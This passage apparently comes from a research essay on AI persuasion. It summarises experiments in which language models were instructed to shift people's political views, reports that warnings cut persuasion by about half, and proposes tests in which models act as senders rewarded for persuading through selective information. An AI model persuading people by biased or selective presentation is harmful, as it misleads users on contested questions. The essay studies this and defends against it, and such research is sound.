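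A model that passed would show that it can do the calculation when told the rule and the size of the pool. A second version could present the same problem as a memo with three reasons and mention only in passing that the trial had ten findings. The difference in results between the two versions would show how much of the error comes from failing to think about selection. Models could also play the sender, which would show whether any of them are as averse to deception as some human senders were, even when their instructions reward persuasion.

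### Warning people about persuasive AI

The evidence on what a warning can do is better for human readers. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their opinion on a political topic, talked with a model instructed to change it, and gave their opinion again. The model nearly always argued against the participant's initial view. For participants who started near the middle of the scale, the researchers randomly chose which side the model argued for.

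Some participants first read a general warning that someone can prompt a model to persuade, and that models may "present information in a biased or selective way". In the second experiment, another group read both this warning and a specific one, which told them that this model had instructions to persuade them and which side it would take.

| Experiment | Participants | Warning | Change in persuasion, on a 100-point scale |
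|---|---|---|---|
| Housing policy | 1,992 | General | −1.8 |
| One of 15 political topics | 1,216 | General | −3.2 |
| One of 15 political topics | 1,216 | General and specific | −3.5 |

Across both experiments, warnings reduced persuasion by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%). They didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally. Naming the direction made no significant difference (p = 0.86).

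The participants probably worked out for themselves which way the model leaned after a few messages in which it kept disagreeing with them, which would explain that last result. A reader needs to know a writer's leaning to infer what is missing, so the specific warning might matter more for a memo that looks neutral. The second experiment also can't rule out a modest benefit, since its estimate of each warning's effect has a margin of error of more than three points.

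It's unclear whether persuasion should have fallen by half. The experiments didn't measure how strong the models' arguments were, so we can't rule out that some participants started to dismiss good evidence. Orchinik and Rand call for research on warnings that make people more discerning, not just more skeptical. The warning to AI agents made them reject helpful advice almost as much as it protected them from malicious advice.

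The general warning also covers mistakes, hidden motives and selective information all at once, so people may have thought about what the model was leaving out, or they may simply have trusted it less. Neither warning included how many arguments the model had to choose from or how good a case it could have made for the opposite side. Readers would need this information to work out how much to discount the arguments.
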